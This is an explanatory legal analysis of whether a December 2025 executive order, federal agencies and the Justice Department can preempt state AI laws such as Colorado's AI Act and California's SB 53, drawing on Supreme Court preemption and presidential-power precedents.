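# Preemption without a statute: the executive branch's power over state AI rules

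## What is preemption, and what does the December 2025 order tell federal agencies to do?

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. It follows from the Supremacy Clause in Article VI of the Constitution, which makes the Constitution and valid federal laws "the supreme Law of the Land" and binds state judges to them, even when state law conflicts with them. Congress and the states often legislate on the same subject, and their rules usually coexist. If the rules cannot coexist, or Congress has decided that they should not, the state rule loses its force.

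Congress has passed no law that displaces state rules on artificial intelligence. On 11 December 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14365, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence" (below, the December 2025 order), which directed the Justice Department and several agencies to use their existing powers against state AI laws. The trade news outlet Broadband Breakfast, in *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), listed the main federal attempts to override those laws as that order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute.

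### Three forms of preemption

In express preemption, Congress states in a statute that federal law displaces state law. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 bars states from regulating the prices, routes and services of airlines, so a state cannot cap the fare from Denver to Chicago. The scope of such a clause depends on its wording. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but would leave generally applicable law in place.

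Field preemption needs no such clause. Courts infer it when federal regulation of a subject is so thorough that it leaves the states no room. In 1973 the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance in Burbank, California, that kept jets from taking off between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m. Congress had never forbidden local curfews, but federal agencies controlled aircraft noise so fully that the city had no say. No comparable federal regulation exists for AI. Andy Jung, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, argued on the Washington Legal Foundation's blog (WLF (2026)) that a Senate bill, the Future of AI Innovation Act, would let federal agencies occupy the field by having a federal center help them write "voluntary best practices". That seems optimistic, since courts have found occupied fields where federal rules were dense and binding.

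Conflict preemption comes in two versions. In the first, a person cannot obey both the state and the federal law. In 2011, for example, the Supreme Court threw out state-law claims that generic drug makers should have added a stronger warning, because federal rules require a generic drug's label to match the brand-name label. In the second, a person could obey both laws, but the state law would obstruct what Congress set out to do. The second version matters more for AI because few state AI laws demand anything that federal law forbids. When the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, proposed its view of state AI laws in July 2026, it described a law like Colorado's as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme".

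In all three forms of preemption, a binding federal law displaces the state law. That federal law can be the Constitution, a statute, or a regulation that an agency adopted under a statute. A president's disapproval of a state law is not enough to preempt it.

### The state laws at stake

The state law federal officials name most often is Colorado's AI Act of 2024. It dealt with "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unlawful differences in how AI systems treat people when helping to decide, for example, who gets a job, a loan or a home. After Elon Musk's company xAI sued and the Justice Department joined the suit, Colorado replaced the act in May 2026 with a narrower law based on notices to the public.

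A handful of states regulate the developers of "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose systems. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires these developers to write and publish safety protocols. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, called it light-touch in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (2025) because every frontier developer already publishes such protocols. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) contains audit and transparency requirements, according to S&P Global's *Companies face compliance limbo as Trump administration targets state AI laws* (2026). Illinois has followed with its own frontier-model law.

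Most state AI laws instead target one harm at a time. The law firm Orrick tracks more than 160 state AI laws in its *AI Law Center* (2025). Those with 2026 start dates include an amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act that covers employers' use of AI and a change to Nebraska's laws on child sexual abuse material. California and New York have laws on companion chatbots, programs that people talk to as they would to a friend. Marc Levy of the Associated Press found in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) that legislators were still working in June on chatbots that talk to children and on AI in the workplace. The tracking firm MultiState counted 145 AI-related state laws from 2025, but its *An Analysis of 2025 State AI Laws & Federal Preemption* (2025), published shortly before the year ended, found broad mandates on the private sector in only 26.

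### The failed moratorium

The administration's allies first tried to block state AI laws through Congress. In mid-2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing those laws as part of the budget reconciliation bill, a type of bill that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas led the effort in the Senate. Backers eventually added an exception for laws on children's online safety and used federal broadband money as leverage, as the December 2025 order later did. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

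The margin overstates senators' hostility to a national standard, because Cruz voted to remove the moratorium once his side had lost. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who led the move to strike it, released a draft bill in March 2026 that would preempt conflicting state laws. The Senate rejected a ban on state rules with no federal rules in their place. The vote left the White House without a statute, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on National AI Policy Framework* (2025), described the order as another approach to the same goal. In November Trump publicly called for one federal standard, and a draft order leaked. Three weeks later he signed an order with almost the same substance.

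### What an executive order can do

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to executive branch officials. It can announce policy and direct those officials to use powers they already hold, but it does not bind states, companies or judges. As Bullock points out, the December 2025 order neither preempts any state AI law nor purports to, despite some headlines. The law firm ZwillGen likewise told its clients in *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) that state AI laws remain enforceable unless a court or Congress acts. Ryan Thompson, a lawyer at Hogan Lovells, told S&P Global that companies should keep complying with a state law until a district court blocks it.

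*Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), as published in the Federal Register, has nine sections and fewer than 1,400 words. Section 1 gives the reasons for the order, and Section 2 sets the policy that the rest of the order refers back to, global AI dominance "through a minimally burdensome national policy framework". The assignments to federal agencies follow.

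| Section | Who must act | Task | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Attorney General | Create an AI Litigation Task Force | 10 January 2026 |
| 4 | Secretary of Commerce | Publish an evaluation that identifies "onerous" state AI laws | 11 March 2026 |
| 5(a) | Commerce Department | Issue a notice on which states may receive leftover broadband money | 11 March 2026 |
| 5(b) | All agencies | Review whether other grants can carry similar conditions | No date |
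| 6 | Chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Open a proceeding on a federal disclosure standard for AI models | 90 days after Commerce identifies the laws |
| 7 | Chairman of the FTC | Issue a policy statement on state laws and "truthful outputs" | 11 March 2026 |
| 8 | Two White House advisers | Draft a legislative recommendation | No date |

Only the Justice Department met its deadline. Attorney General Pam Bondi set up the task force on 9 January, a day early, as the law firm Baker Botts noted in *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape*. Its "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws that are inconsistent with the policy in section 2. A state may lawfully disagree with the president about how much regulation AI needs, so the task force also needs a legal ground for each challenge. Section 3 lists three: that the state law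 unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is "otherwise unlawful" in the attorney general's judgment.

The Commerce evaluation was meant to precede the lawsuits and inform them. At a minimum, it has to identify laws that make AI models "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that compel disclosures in violation of the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution. In February, two House Republicans, Gabe Evans of Colorado and Nick Langworthy of New York, asked Commerce to include their own states' laws, the Colorado act and the RAISE Act respectively. The leaked draft of the order criticized California's SB 53 by name and dismissed catastrophic risk from AI as a "purely speculative suspicion". The signed version names only Colorado's law, and Bullock lowered the odds that federal officials would go after SB 53 from "virtually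 certain" to "merely probable". The targets remained uncertain because Commerce missed its deadline and had still not published the evaluation when Jung wrote on 22 June.

Under Section 5, states whose laws Commerce identifies as onerous are to lose access to non-deployment funds from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". BEAD is a $42.45 billion federal grant program from 2021, and the non-deployment funds are the money left after the states' approved network-building projects, about $21 billion. Commerce missed its deadline here too, and states were still waiting for any guidance on the money in late September, according to Roll Call's *Senators press administration for answers on broadband funds* (2026).

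Section 5(b) gets less attention but reaches further. Every agency must consider whether it could make its discretionary grants, the ones it has latitude in awarding, conditional on a state not enacting a conflicting AI law. A state that already has such a law could sign a binding agreement not to enforce it during the grant. These laws include any that the task force has challenged, so a lawsuit could put a state's grants at risk before a judge rules. Bullock considers section 5 the part of the order with the most potential to affect state legislation, because a legislature can drop a bill for fear of losing money even if the bill could not be preempted.

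The FCC, which regulates communications networks, has the most conditional assignment. Its chairman must start a proceeding "to determine whether to adopt" a reporting and disclosure standard that would preempt conflicting state laws. The chairman has 90 days to do so after Commerce publishes its identification of state laws, and no duty to act if Commerce never publishes it. *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* (2026), by the law firm K&L Gates, counted the FCC proceeding among the stalled steps in May. That was accurate, but the FCC had missed no deadline because Commerce had not yet published.

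The order gives the FTC less discretion than the FCC, which may decide whether to act. The FTC must issue a statement explaining when the federal ban on deceptive business practices preempts state laws that require changes to truthful AI outputs. The theory is that a company deceives its customers if it alters a model's accurate answer to satisfy a state. In April, an FTC spokesman told Axios that the statement would come out "very soon" (*Trump's missed AI deadlines*). On 1 July, sixteen weeks after the deadline, the commissioners voted 2 to 0 to seek public comment on a draft, which Broadband Breakfast was still describing as a proposal at the end of November. Axios attributed the delays partly to the agencies having little time to devise novel policies that would survive in court.

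### The exceptions that cover only one section

Section 8 directs two presidential advisers to write a recommendation to Congress for a uniform federal framework. The recommendation may not propose preempting otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, on AI computing and data center infrastructure (apart from generally applicable permitting reforms), or on a state's own purchase and use of AI. The White House released the four-page recommendation on 20 March 2026.

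These exceptions apply only to the legislative recommendation. The list opens with the words "The legislative recommendation called for in subsection (a)", and sections 3 and 5 contain no similar exceptions. The task force may therefore still sue over a child-safety law, and an agency may still hold such a law against a state that wants a grant. Readers have often taken the exceptions for limits on the whole order. ZwillGen told clients that the order carves child safety protections out of "federal preemption efforts", and S&P Global reported the exception in similarly general terms.

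Some conservative commentators expected officials to leave child safety laws alone as a matter of discretion. Bullock doubted that this could work as a blanket policy, because the category is loosely defined and a state could recast much of what the White House dislikes as protection for minors. Companion-chatbot laws are a borderline case. Within days of the signing, lawyers at Morrison Foerster (2025) wondered whether the California and New York statutes would appear on the Commerce list.

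Section 9 limits the rest of the order. Officials must carry out the order "consistent with applicable law", and nothing in it impairs the authority that statutes give to an agency. The order therefore gives no one new power. If the broadband statute does not let Commerce refuse money to a state because of its AI law, section 5 does not change that. Section 9 also rules out any right that a private party could enforce against the government, so a company cannot sue to make Commerce publish its list.

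### The administration's case and the first reply

Trump gives three reasons in section 1. First, fifty states make for fifty regulatory regimes, which are hardest on start-ups. Second, some states require companies to build "ideological bias" into their models, and the Colorado act "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. Third, some state laws regulate conduct beyond the state's own borders. All three reasons reflect concern about a race with foreign rivals. The accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), says the most restrictive states should not dictate national policy. That worry is reasonable, because a developer offers much the same model everywhere, so the strictest large state can end up setting the terms for the other forty-nine.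 Evans and Langworthy said the RAISE Act turned New York into a "de facto national regulator".

The evidence for a patchwork is weaker than the fact sheet suggests. Its figure of more than 1,000 AI bills counts proposals, most of which never become law, and most that pass deal with a single harm. An adviser at the accounting firm KPMG told S&P Global that most large companies build one internal program around international standards rather than tailoring compliance to each state. That is little evidence about start-ups, the companies section 1 singles out, and the number of laws doesn't show how much they cost.

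A group of State Attorneys General (2026) responded to the FTC's version of the argument about bias, writing that removing unlawful bias from a model is "a Feature, not a Bug" and that the agency had given the false impression that state and federal law cannot both govern AI. The two sides disagree about what a truthful output is. If a hiring model ranks applicants by patterns from an employer's past decisions, federal officials can see a corrected ranking as false, while a state can see the original ranking as the error.

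The critics' broadest objection is about presidential power, and it applies even if all of Trump's reasons are sound. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy and civil liberties group, wrote four days after the signing that "the president does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws". Even Jung, who wants federal action on AI and thinks a patchwork of state rules is coming, concluded that Congress is "the only branch with the authority for broad preemption".

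## Can the president or an agency override a state law without a new act of Congress?

The president cannot override a state law alone, but an agency sometimes can if Congress has already given it power over the subject. Whether agencies can override state AI laws therefore depends on what existing statutes cover, and most lawyers think they are unlikely to succeed. Gibson Dunn's *President Trump's Latest Executive Order on AI Seeks to Preempt State Laws* (2025) advised businesses that the agency initiatives were "unlikely to find a legal basis for broad preemption".

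Courts ask in turn whether any federal law could preempt the state law, whether Congress gave the agency that issued the federal law power over the subject, and how much weight the agency's own view of the state law deserves. The president may also be able to avoid these questions by using the power over foreign affairs.

### Is there a federal law to do the preempting?

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered the secretary of commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills and keep them running, a few hours before a nationwide steelworkers' strike was due to start. No statute authorized the order, so government lawyers relied on the president's general executive power, his command of the armed forces and his duty to see that the laws are carried out. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for the mill owners in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). Justice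 Hugo Black wrote that the power to issue such an order "must stem either from an act of Congress or from the Constitution itself". He also counted it against Truman that Congress had considered allowing such seizures in 1947 and voted against it.

Lawyers now rely more on Justice Robert Jackson's concurrence in *Youngstown* than on Black's opinion. Jackson sorted presidential acts by their relation to Congress. A president has the most power when Congress has authorized the act. When Congress has been silent, the president has only the powers that the Constitution gives the office, and acts in a "zone of twilight" where events may matter more than theory. When a president defies the will of Congress, the president's power is "at its lowest ebb".

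Trump signed the December 2025 order under "the authority vested in me as President", and the text published in the Federal Register cites no statute that lets a president displace state law. The few statutes it cites concern specific tasks, such as the broadband grants. Section 1 describes the order as a stopgap "until such a national standard exists".

The Senate's earlier rejection of a moratorium on state AI laws is not quite enough to put the order in Jackson's weakest category, because the senators took a clause out of a bill and enacted nothing about what the president may do. Black did, however, give weight to a similar rejected proposal. The category makes little difference here, because even in the zone of twilight a president needs some constitutional power to draw on, and the Constitution contains no general presidential power over state legislation.

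The Supreme Court has likewise required a legal text in preemption cases. Congress put controls on petroleum prices in 1973 and let them expire in 1981. In 1986, Puerto Rico capped the profit margins of gasoline wholesalers. Oil companies sued, arguing that Congress had chosen a free market for the whole country by ending its own controls. The Court unanimously rejected that argument in *Puerto Rico Department of Consumer Affairs v. Isla Petroleum Corp.* (1988). Justice Antonin Scalia allowed that members of Congress might have wanted a free market, but wrote that "unenacted approvals, beliefs, and desires are not laws".

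Although it opposed price controls, the Reagan administration had supported Puerto Rico. Scalia borrowed the government's joke that the repeal had not left behind "a preemptive grin without a statutory cat". The government's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Petitioners* includes the heading "Only an operative federal statute can preempt state law".

The AI case is much the same. A "minimally burdensome" national policy also reflects a wish for a lightly regulated market, this time a president's. Scalia did allow one exception. If Congress has built a comprehensive scheme and deliberately left part of the field unregulated, a court may infer that states must leave that part unregulated too. This exception might matter for AI inside a product that federal agencies already regulate closely, such as a medical device, but no such scheme surrounds general-purpose models.

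In *Kansas v. Garcia* (Alito, 2020), Kansas had convicted three restaurant workers, who lacked permission to work in the United States, for putting other people's Social Security numbers on their tax forms. The workers argued, among other things, that the state prosecutions interfered with federal officials' choices about whom to pursue. Justice Samuel Alito wrote for the 5 to 4 majority that the Supremacy Clause gives priority to federal laws, "not the criminal law enforcement priorities or preferences of federal officers".

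Alito's majority opinion held that a state prosecution is not preempted just because it upsets federal priorities. A lawyer for the administration could reply that Kansas and the federal government were not really at odds, since federal agents had worked on all three investigations and the Justice Department supported Kansas in the Supreme Court. But Alito did not rely on that cooperation for this point, and the same reasoning covers a state AI law that interferes with White House priorities but conflicts with no federal statute.

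### Did Congress give the agency power over the subject?

The Supreme Court held in *City of New York v. FCC* (1988) that the "Laws of the United States" in the Supremacy Clause include regulations "properly adopted in accordance with statutory authorization". In practice, these are usually notice-and-comment rules, which have the force of law and which agencies adopt under authority from Congress after hearing from the public.

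An agency with the right statute can override a good deal of state law, as California home buyers discovered in the early 1980s. Many mortgages contain a "due-on-sale" clause, which lets the lender demand full repayment when the owner sells the house. In 1976 the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, which supervised federal savings and loan associations, issued a regulation confirming that the associations could use these clauses. California's highest court then ruled that lenders could enforce the clauses only when a sale put their security at risk. When three buyers refused to pay a higher interest rate, the lender, Fidelity Federal, began to foreclose.

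The Supreme Court ruled for the lender in *Fidelity Federal Savings & Loan Association v. de la Cuesta* (1982). "Federal regulations have no less preemptive effect than federal statutes," Justice Harry Blackmun wrote. Congress had never told the Board that it could displace state property law, but the Court did not require this. The Court found it sufficient that a 1933 act empowered the Board to regulate how these lenders operated and that the Board had meant to override the California rule.

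The Board permitted due-on-sale clauses but did not require them, so a lender could have obeyed both the Board and California by never enforcing one. The California rule was preempted anyway because it took away a choice that the Board wanted lenders to have. This reasoning is useful to an administration that dislikes regulation, because an agency with power over AI developers could preempt state restrictions by granting developers a freedom that those restrictions would obstruct. The freedom would still have to concern something within the agency's authority. In her *De la Cuesta* concurrence, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor cautioned that the Board could not displace tax statutes or zoning ordinances that were not directly related to savings and loan practices.

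Four years later the FCC lost a case because it lacked the power that the Board had. The FCC wanted states to use its depreciation methods when they set local phone rates. Depreciation is the rate at which telephone companies write off the cost of their equipment, and it affects what customers pay. The FCC's defenders argued that state refusals would frustrate the federal policy of increasing competition. But in the Communications Act of 1934, Congress had denied the FCC jurisdiction over service within a state.

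In *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), the Supreme Court held that an agency "literally has no power to act", let alone preempt state law, until Congress confers that power. The majority declined to consider the FCC's argument that its policy was better for the national network, since "only Congress can rewrite this statute".

This does not mean that courts generally favor the states in these disputes. In *New York v. FERC* (2002), New York argued that courts should presume that federal regulators have not displaced state law. The Supreme Court said this presumption does not apply when the dispute is over the limits of an agency's power. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission won because Congress had clearly given it jurisdiction over the transmission of electricity between states.

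### How much does the agency's own opinion count?

Even when a valid federal law exists, a court must decide whether the state law conflicts with it. The agency usually has a view on that question, and the Supreme Court has given such views very different weight depending on what supported them.

Alexis Geier was hurt in a crash while driving a Honda Accord without a driver's airbag, and sued Honda under District of Columbia tort law, which lets people sue for injuries. Honda had complied with a federal safety standard that let manufacturers choose among airbags, automatic seatbelts and other devices while the Department of Transportation phased them in. Breyer (2000), writing for a 5 to 4 majority in *Geier v. American Honda Motor Company*, held that a duty to install airbags would have obstructed the mix of devices the department wanted. The department had not addressed preemption when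 it adopted the standard. It gave its view later, in the government's brief, and the Court gave that view "some weight" because the subject was technical and its history complicated.

The Court later limited *Geier* in *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), unanimously allowing a lawsuit over a type of seatbelt that the same federal standard permitted. According to SCOTUSblog, the decision confined this kind of preemption to cases where the agency's records show a significant commitment to manufacturers' choice. An agency therefore does not override state law merely by giving manufacturers options.

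Diana Levine, a musician in Vermont, lost an arm to gangrene after a clinic used a risky method to inject her with an anti-nausea drug. A jury found the drug's warning label inadequate. The manufacturer, Wyeth, argued that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the label, and cited a 2006 regulation on drug labels. In the preamble, the explanatory text before the rules, the FDA had declared that its approval of a label preempted conflicting state law.

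In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 for Levine. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that agencies "have no special authority to pronounce on pre-emption absent delegation by Congress". Congress sometimes delegates that authority, and the Court's examples included the FCC's authority over state laws that keep companies from providing telecommunications service. Without such a grant, the weight courts give an agency's view of how a state law affects the federal scheme depends on its "thoroughness, consistency, and persuasiveness". The FDA's view earned little weight because the agency told states in 2000 that its planned rule would not preempt their laws, then said the opposite six years later without letting them comment.

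The two cases differ mainly in what the agency had done before it gave its opinion. The Department of Transportation had adopted a binding regulation based on a deliberate choice, while the FDA had given only an opinion. In the Transportation case, the Court used the department's view to confirm a conflict that the Court had already found on its own.

The FTC's proposed statement on AI is closer to the FDA's preamble. It is a policy statement, which announces how an agency reads or will enforce a law but does not itself bind the public. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the FTC accepts that its governing act does not expressly preempt state law and relies on implied conflict. The FTC avoided one of the FDA's mistakes by asking for public comment. Consistency will be harder to show, since Bullock could find no earlier instance of the agency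 using its ban on deception to preempt a state civil rights or consumer protection law. A judge might still find the FTC's reasoning convincing but would owe it no deference.

Courts used to defer much more to agencies on other questions. Under the Supreme Court's 1984 *Chevron* decision, judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute even if they would have read it differently. The Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now find the best reading themselves, though they may still draw on the agency's reasoning. If Congress has clearly left a decision to the agency, judges must respect that, but they determine the limits of the agency's discretion.

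In one respect, *Loper Bright* changed preemption less than one might expect, because courts had not been giving *Chevron* deference to an agency's bare claim that state law must yield. In its comment on *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the *Harvard Law Review* noted that the Court treated preemption "as a category apart". Policy statements had not qualified for *Chevron* deference either. *United States v. Mead Corp.* (2001) grouped them with agency manuals and enforcement guidelines, which fall outside *Chevron*.

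The larger change concerns the scope of an agency's power. As recently as 2013, the Court held in *City of Arlington v. FCC* that judges should defer even to an agency's reasonable view of how far its own authority reached. An agency claiming that a 1934 statute gives it power over AI would have needed that deference, but judges now interpret the statute without it.

The major questions doctrine makes the reading stricter still by requiring an agency that claims a power of vast economic or political significance to point to clear authorization from Congress. The Court relied on the doctrine in 2022 to reject a federal plan for moving electricity generation away from coal, and in 2023 to stop President Joe Biden from canceling about $430 billion in student debt. It has also required unusually clear language before an agency can upset the balance between federal and state power, as in its 2021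 decision against a federal ban on evictions. In 2006, before the doctrine had its present name, the Court refused to let an attorney general use federal drug law to stop doctors from assisting suicides that Oregon allowed.

I doubt that an agency can defend preempting state AI laws as a smaller claim of power than the ones in these cases, although it is fair to distinguish agencies that wanted to regulate more from one that only clears away state laws. To preempt a state AI law, the agency must first establish that AI falls within its jurisdiction, and a later chairman could use the same jurisdiction to regulate the industry heavily. According to Bullock, courts are much less willing to accept creative readings of old statutes now than they were ten years ago.

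### The foreign-affairs argument

The best precedent for a president acting without Congress comes from a dispute over Holocaust-era insurance. A 1999 California law required insurers doing business in the state to disclose policies that they or related companies had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945. Under an agreement with the Clinton administration, Germany set up a compensation fund of 10 billion Deutsche marks. In return, American officials promised to try to persuade state governments to treat the fund as the only remedy.

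In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down California's disclosure law by 5 votes to 4. Congress had not approved the agreement with Germany, and its text did not displace state law. Justice David Souter's majority opinion nonetheless found that California was interfering with the president's foreign policy, as expressed in that agreement and similar ones. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote for the four dissenters, who came from both wings of the Court, that the agreements did not mention disclosure laws and that courts should find preemption only where the president has clearly addressed the issue.

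*Garamendi* is hard to reconcile with the requirement in *Isla Petroleum* and *Garcia* that preemption rest on a text, but it gives the administration a real basis for claiming preemption. The administration could argue that a state that slows the leading American developers in the race for "global AI dominance" weakens the president's bargaining position abroad, much as California weakened Clinton's with Germany. Judges know little about the balance of power in AI and tend to defer to presidents on national security.

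The Court limited *Garamendi* five years later, in the case of José Medellín, a Mexican citizen whom Texas had sentenced to death without telling him of his treaty right to contact his consulate. The International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had to review his case and those of dozens of other Mexicans, and President George W. Bush instructed state courts to comply. Bush had a stronger foreign-policy claim than any in the December 2025 order, because the country was violating an international obligation and everyone agreed that compliance was in the national interest.

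In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) the Court held, 6 to 3, that Bush's instruction did not bind Texas. Chief Justice John Roberts applied Jackson's categories and found that the Senate, in approving the treaties, had not made such rulings enforceable in American courts, and that the president could not do so on his own. Roberts said *Garamendi* and the earlier cases behind it covered only the settlement of claims against foreign governments or their nationals, which Congress had tolerated for generations. Texas executed Medellín that August.

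"AI dominance" falls well outside that line. It settles no claims, and it comes from a domestic order, not an agreement with a foreign government. State AI laws mostly apply the same rules to developers from any country. A state that banned models from one named country would be more vulnerable under *Garamendi* than California is over SB 53, though the White House might support the ban. Section 3 of the order does not list foreign affairs among the grounds on which the AI Litigation Task Force may sue, but the phrase "otherwise unlawful" is broad enough that it could be read to include it.

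The argument would be stronger if the president made an agreement with other governments on how to test or disclose frontier models and a state law interfered with it. Even so, *Medellín* would remain an obstacle. The Court has also recently been reluctant to accept foreign affairs as a substitute for legislation. In February 2026 it held, 6 to 3, that an emergency-powers statute did not authorize Trump's tariffs, and Roberts and two other justices in the majority would have applied the major questions doctrine even though the tariffs affected foreign relations.

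Jackson saw this problem in 1952, when Truman's lawyers defended the seizure of the steel mills by arguing that troops in Korea needed steel. He wrote that no doctrine seemed more "sinister and alarming" than one that let a president gain mastery over the country's internal affairs by committing its forces abroad. A president could base such a claim on a race for technological supremacy even more easily than on a war, because the race has no obvious end.

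### Two imaginary measures against SB 53

If Trump signed an order that said only "California's SB 53 is void," a court would find no statute, treaty or regulation behind it. The president's view that SB 53 harms national policy is a preference of the kind that Alito distinguished from law. The court would not need to consider delegated power or deference. California could still penalize a developer that relied on the order and stopped publishing its safety protocols. If the order cited a statute, the dispute would be over what Congress had authorized in that statute.

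Suppose the FCC, after public comment, adopted a rule that required AI developers to make a short list of disclosures and barred states from requiring more. If valid, the rule would be federal law, and the Supreme Court would treat it like a statute in deciding whether it overrides state law.

The rule would most likely fail on the question of whether the FCC has the authority to issue it. In the Communications Act, Congress gave the FCC authority over communication by wire and radio. The FCC could argue that this covers AI models because people reach them over networks, but by that reasoning it could regulate banks and newspapers too. Its express authority to preempt state barriers to telecommunications would not help, since SB 53 does not stop anyone from offering telephone or similar service. As Bullock notes, the FCC had never before asserted significant regulatory authority over AI development.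 A court would decide the matter without deferring to the FCC and would probably ask for clear authorization from Congress. It would also consider *Mozilla v. FCC*, a 2019 appeals court ruling that threw out the FCC's blanket preemption of state net neutrality laws.

If it did not, SB 53 would be at serious risk of preemption. A developer could obey both governments by publishing everything California requires, but mortgage lenders could also have obeyed both, and the state rule they faced was still preempted. A court could readily find that California was obstructing a federal decision to keep disclosure short. It would give the FCC's explanation, backed by a full record of public comments, the kind of weight the Supreme Court gave the Department of Transportation's in *Geier*.

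The rule would also have a practical advantage over the one-sentence order, even if courts eventually struck it down. It would ordinarily take effect unless a court suspended it, and a direct challenge to an FCC order has to go to a federal appeals court, which can take a year or more to rule. In the meantime, developers could cite the rule whenever California asked for their safety protocols.

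## On what grounds can the Justice Department sue a state over its AI law?

The Justice Department can sue a state without waiting for an agency to write a rule, which makes lawsuits the quickest tool in the December 2025 order. It must show that it has the right to bring the case and that the state law violates the Constitution, a federal statute or a federal regulation. The AI Litigation Task Force handles these lawsuits. *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) describes a separate unit that coordinates criminal and civil enforcement involving AI.

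### Getting into court

Federal courts hear only real disputes, so every plaintiff needs standing, meaning a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a court order could remedy. A company subject to a state AI law can easily show standing, because it must spend money to comply or risk a fine. The federal government suffers no such direct injury when California makes a developer publish its safety protocols.

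The department has met the same difficulty in its suits over state climate laws. In one *Complaint* (2025), it claimed standing as a sovereign whose laws states must respect, as an owner of property and money, and as the protector of the public's welfare. The State of New York (2026) answered that the government had shown no injury on any of these grounds. Adeline Rolnick, who represented an environmental group in the Vermont case, told the judge that the federal theory would create a "roving license" to attack any state law an administration disliked, as Insurance Journal (2026) reported. In an AI case, the department could add that federal agencies buy models that a state law might alter.

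The department's best precedent is *Arizona v. United States* (2012), in which it sued over Arizona's immigration law and the Supreme Court threw out three of the four provisions in dispute. In that case, though, the department was defending extensive federal immigration statutes. The lack of such statutes for AI weakens both its standing and its preemption argument.

The department also needs a cause of action, meaning a legal right to bring this kind of suit. The Supreme Court held in *Armstrong v. Exceptional Child Center* (2015) that the Supremacy Clause does not supply one. Federal courts can still use their equity power, the traditional authority to issue injunctions, to stop officials from enforcing a preempted law. The United States has sued in equity since at least the 1890s, when the Court upheld an injunction against the leaders of the Pullman railroad strike. It is unclear how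 far that power reaches when no statute authorizes the suit. The Court took up the question in 2021, after the Biden administration sued Texas over an abortion law, but dismissed the case without answering it. In the Vermont climate case, opponents of the federal suit argued in a *Memorandum in Support* (2026) that the government had no cause of action.

Courts have been stricter when the government sues to protect other people's constitutional rights. In 1980 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a Justice Department suit over police brutality in Philadelphia because no statute authorized the suit. By that reasoning, a company would have to bring its own free speech claim.

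Under 42 U.S.C. 2000h-2, part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the attorney general may join a lawsuit that someone else has already filed over the denial of equal protection on account of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. The attorney general must first certify that the case is of general public importance. xAI sued over Colorado's AI Act on 9 April 2026, and the department filed its own complaint in that case on 24 April. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026), xAI raised four constitutional objections and the department raised only equal protection.

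Finally, the suit needs a defendant whom the judge can order to stop enforcing the law. State immunity generally keeps a company from suing the state itself in federal court, so xAI sued Philip Weiser, the Colorado attorney general, who alone could enforce the act. The United States can sue a state by name, but an injunction against the state binds only the people who act for it. Such an order would not stop injured users from suing operators under California's companion-chatbot law.

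### Existing federal regulations

Existing federal regulations give the Justice Department a strong preemption claim mainly when the AI is part of a closely regulated product. Federal law expressly bars states from imposing different safety requirements on high-risk medical devices that the FDA has approved. If a state ordered the maker of such a device to retrain its AI, the department could sue in equity to defend a federal regulation, and it would probably win.

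State legislators can avoid such a suit by exempting those products, as Colorado's did for AI systems with FDA approval in the 2024 act. Bullock also pointed out in December 2025 that companies can bring preemption cases themselves. He reasoned that if a costly state AI law were plainly preempted, some company would already have sued, and he knew of no such suit against the best-known laws. He expected "slim pickings" for the task force. xAI's suit four months later supports his view, since preemption was not among its four objections.

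### The burden on interstate commerce

Courts have inferred the dormant Commerce Clause from Congress's constitutional power over commerce among the states. It forbids states to discriminate against or unduly burden interstate commerce, even where Congress has passed no law. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argued in September 2025 that some state AI laws break this rule. Its argument is a constitutional form of the White House's worry that one strict state can set the rules for the rest. xAI made the same argument about Colorado's act, which it said covered any system that affected even one Colorado resident, wherever the developer had built it.

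Pork producers had made nearly the same argument against a California law that bans the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in very small pens. Californians eat about 13 percent of the country's pork and import almost all of it, so most of the cost of new barns falls on farmers elsewhere. The producers said that a state may not pass a law whose practical effect is to control business in other states.

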